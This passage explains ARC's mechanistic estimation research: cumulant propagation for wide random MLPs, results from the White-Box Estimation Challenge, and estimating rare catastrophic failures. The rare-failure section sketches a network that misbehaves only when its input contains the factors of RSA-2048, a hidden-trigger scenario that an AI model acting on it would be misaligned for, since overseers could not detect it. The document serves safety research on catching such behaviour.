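The most developed result is for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks that alternate between multiplying by a table of weights and replacing negative values with 0. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow the standard bell curve. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not Gabriel Wu, who wrote the 2025 thesis on estimators.) The algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and never runs the network on an input.

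It extends covariance propagation by tracking more cumulants, which are quantities that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and the third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a joint normal distribution. For a single quantity X with average m, the third cumulant is the average of (X − m)³. It is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for a distribution with a long right tail.

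Suppose a neuron receives a value from a standard normal distribution and replaces it with 0 if it is negative. The result has a mean of 0.40, a variance of 0.34 and a third cumulant of 0.33, so it is far from normal. If the next layer adds 256 independent values like this, with weights of +0.088 or −0.088 chosen at random, the sum has a variance of 0.68 but a third cumulant of typically about 0.004, because the third cumulant depends on the cubes of the weights, which are tiny and mostly cancel. In wider networks, the sums are closer to normal, so ignoring the higher-order cumulants matters less.

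The algorithm chooses a maximum order K and works forward from the inputs:

1. When the network multiplies by a table of weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step is exact for the cumulants it tracks.
2. When the network replaces negative values with 0, approximate that function by a polynomial that fits well under the estimated bell curve, and use the polynomial to estimate the new cumulants.
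3. At the output, return the first-order cumulants.

This simple version isn't accurate enough. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not. Wu and colleagues therefore take more care with cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, and for odd K they also track a total from the next order up. When they removed these two corrections, the error stopped shrinking with width.

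A third-order table for 256 neurons has 256³ entries, almost 17 million. Storing it as a combination of smaller tables gives the same answer and cuts the computation by a factor of about n, where n is the network's width. With this improvement, Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough error tolerance ε, the algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², while sampling needs n²/ε². Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to others.

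### Gains at small depth, and failure at large depth

Wu and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using values of K from 1 to 4. They compared each estimate with an average over about 17 billion samples. At width 256, the results for the faster version were:

| Hidden layers | Result compared with sampling at equal computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Error about 1,000 times lower |
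| 4 | Error about 10–100 times lower |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says its algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

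The method fails in deep networks because each layer's approximations add to the error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. If so, a network twice as deep must also be twice as wide to keep the same bound. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the depth grows without limit, or for a narrow network when the required error becomes very small.

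### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these algorithms. Contestants submit a program that estimates the average outputs of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget. The program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget it uses, or by a set minimum share if it uses less. Lower scores are better. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

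The first main phase used networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. The budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) surveyed the methods that contestants had published by August. One contestant had measured the variance of a single run as 0.0405. Dividing that by 65,000 runs gives an expected score of about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷, and plain sampling scored 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

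The best published entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better, and was mainly a refined form of sampling. In these networks, doubling an input doubles the output, so only the direction of the input has to vary. The entry replaced random inputs with 66,048 evenly spread directions. It also used a mechanistic estimate of the activations at layer 9 to correct the sampled averages, which lowered the error by about 18%.

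Purely mechanistic methods did worse. The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant's finding that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32, where the method was also unstable. The contestant also found that an error in the estimated averages neither grows nor fades from layer to layer, so the errors from all 32 layers accumulate. The team behind the best published entry also built a compressed cumulant method, whose error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method but still about eight times that of evenly spread sampling.

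The organizers then changed the networks to 16 layers and a width of 1,024. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says the aim was to make cumulant methods more competitive. If we ignore the constant in the conjectured error formula, third-order propagation should have a relative error of (32/256)³ = 1/512 in the first phase and (16/1,024)³ = 1/262,144 in the second. Sampling with the whole budget has a relative error of about 1/65,000 in both.

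504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, published a detailed account of one cumulant method while the second phase was still open. These were the scores around 10 September:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ARC's covariance propagation | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 504aldo's cumulant method (10th of 139) | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Leading entry | about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cumulant method beat plain sampling by a factor of about 200. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing the contributions from earlier layers. Anthropic's model Claude wrote all the code. Adding an approximation of the fourth-order cumulants roughly halved the error. The approximation relies on one constant per layer, which 504aldo fitted on eight networks and assumed would hold for others, a step that isn't mechanistic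 by ARC's strict rule.

In September 504aldo didn't know how the leading entries worked. Submissions closed on 17 October, and the final ranking depends on a new set of networks. No announcement of winners for either phase seems to have appeared by early December. The public scores support ARC's expectation for wide networks of moderate depth. They are evidence against it for narrow, deep networks, but weak evidence, because the principle is that a good mechanistic estimator exists, and a summer's search may have missed it.

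### Estimating the probability of rare failures

ARC wants these estimates mainly for events that are too rare to sample. *Low Probability Estimation*, a post by a former ARC researcher, describes this as one of the two main applications of ARC's explanations, along with mechanistic anomaly detection.

If an event has a small probability p, estimating p from N sampled inputs gives a mean squared error of about p/N. Always guessing zero gives a squared error of p². So when p is below 1/N, sampling has a larger error than guessing zero.

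ARC plans to train a network against its estimated catastrophe rate and to search for types of input that raise this rate. Some of these inputs may be impossible to produce. For example, a network might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a code-breaking challenge. Its developers would want to remove that behaviour without having to factor the number.

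*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes the first experiments, which ARC published in 2024 and which used small language models, transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would produce a particular rare token. One type of method searched for inputs that lead to the token, and corrected the estimate for that search. Another fitted a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolated to the rare case. Both did better than plain sampling, but the search, which has to find examples of the rare event, did better than the extrapolation.

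In 2026 Wu and colleagues had better results with a mechanistic method, though on random networks. They changed the last step of a network with four hidden layers of width 256 so that it output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output was then the probability of exceeding 3. They compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling on 5,695 inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation. Sampling that many inputs is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. It remained the best of the methods they tested until the probability was almost 10,000 times lower.

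The estimate also changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train a network to improve it. In principle, this could teach a network to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred during training. As a first test, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using only mechanistic estimates of the difference between them. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because their guarantees apply to random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

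### Advice for trained networks

In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important. An algorithm that tracks only low orders will miss them, so the advice would have to specify them. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights, and the inductive step would be a method for updating the advice after each step of training.

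ARC's furthest published attempt concerns two-layer networks whose first layer is random and very wide, and training changes only the second layer. The network's output is approximately a polynomial in its inputs. The advice lists the polynomial's coefficients, which ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is extremely wide, the estimator has enough time to do this by brute force. For more moderate widths, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025.

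A more general idea is for the advice to describe a structured distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The estimator could then treat the network as random again, but with respect to the new distribution. ARC has sketched how this might work:

1. Find an estimator that works without advice on every network whose weights can't be compressed.
2. For any other network, let the advice be a compressed version of the weights, from which a program can quickly rebuild them.
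3. Check that the advice does rebuild the weights, then apply the first estimator to the compressed version.

The hope is that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the weights compressible, so none of it remains in the compressed version.

Hilton's logic circuit shows how description length relates to surprise. Knowing the two patterns shortens the circuit's description from 45 bits to 22, plus a few bits to describe the patterns. The 23 bits saved equal the surprise of the explanation. For a neural network, a natural starting distribution is the one from which the developer drew the initial weights, and using it would make the choice of reference class less arbitrary. But weights are continuous, so the number of bits saved would still depend on how precisely we record them.

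ARC doesn't think the proposal works exactly as stated. A network might first put its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and then use the result to process its input. The structure that matters would be in that result, and compressing the original weights might not reveal it. The estimator would need a compressed version of the result instead, and ARC hasn't given a general rule for deciding what to compress.

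It is also unclear whether an explaining algorithm could find the compressed version as quickly as training finds the weights. ARC considered this promising enough to explore in 2025, and in 2026 it still listed trained networks as a key open challenge. ARC doesn't seem to have published a test of a structured weight distribution on any trained network, even one as small as those in AlgZoo.
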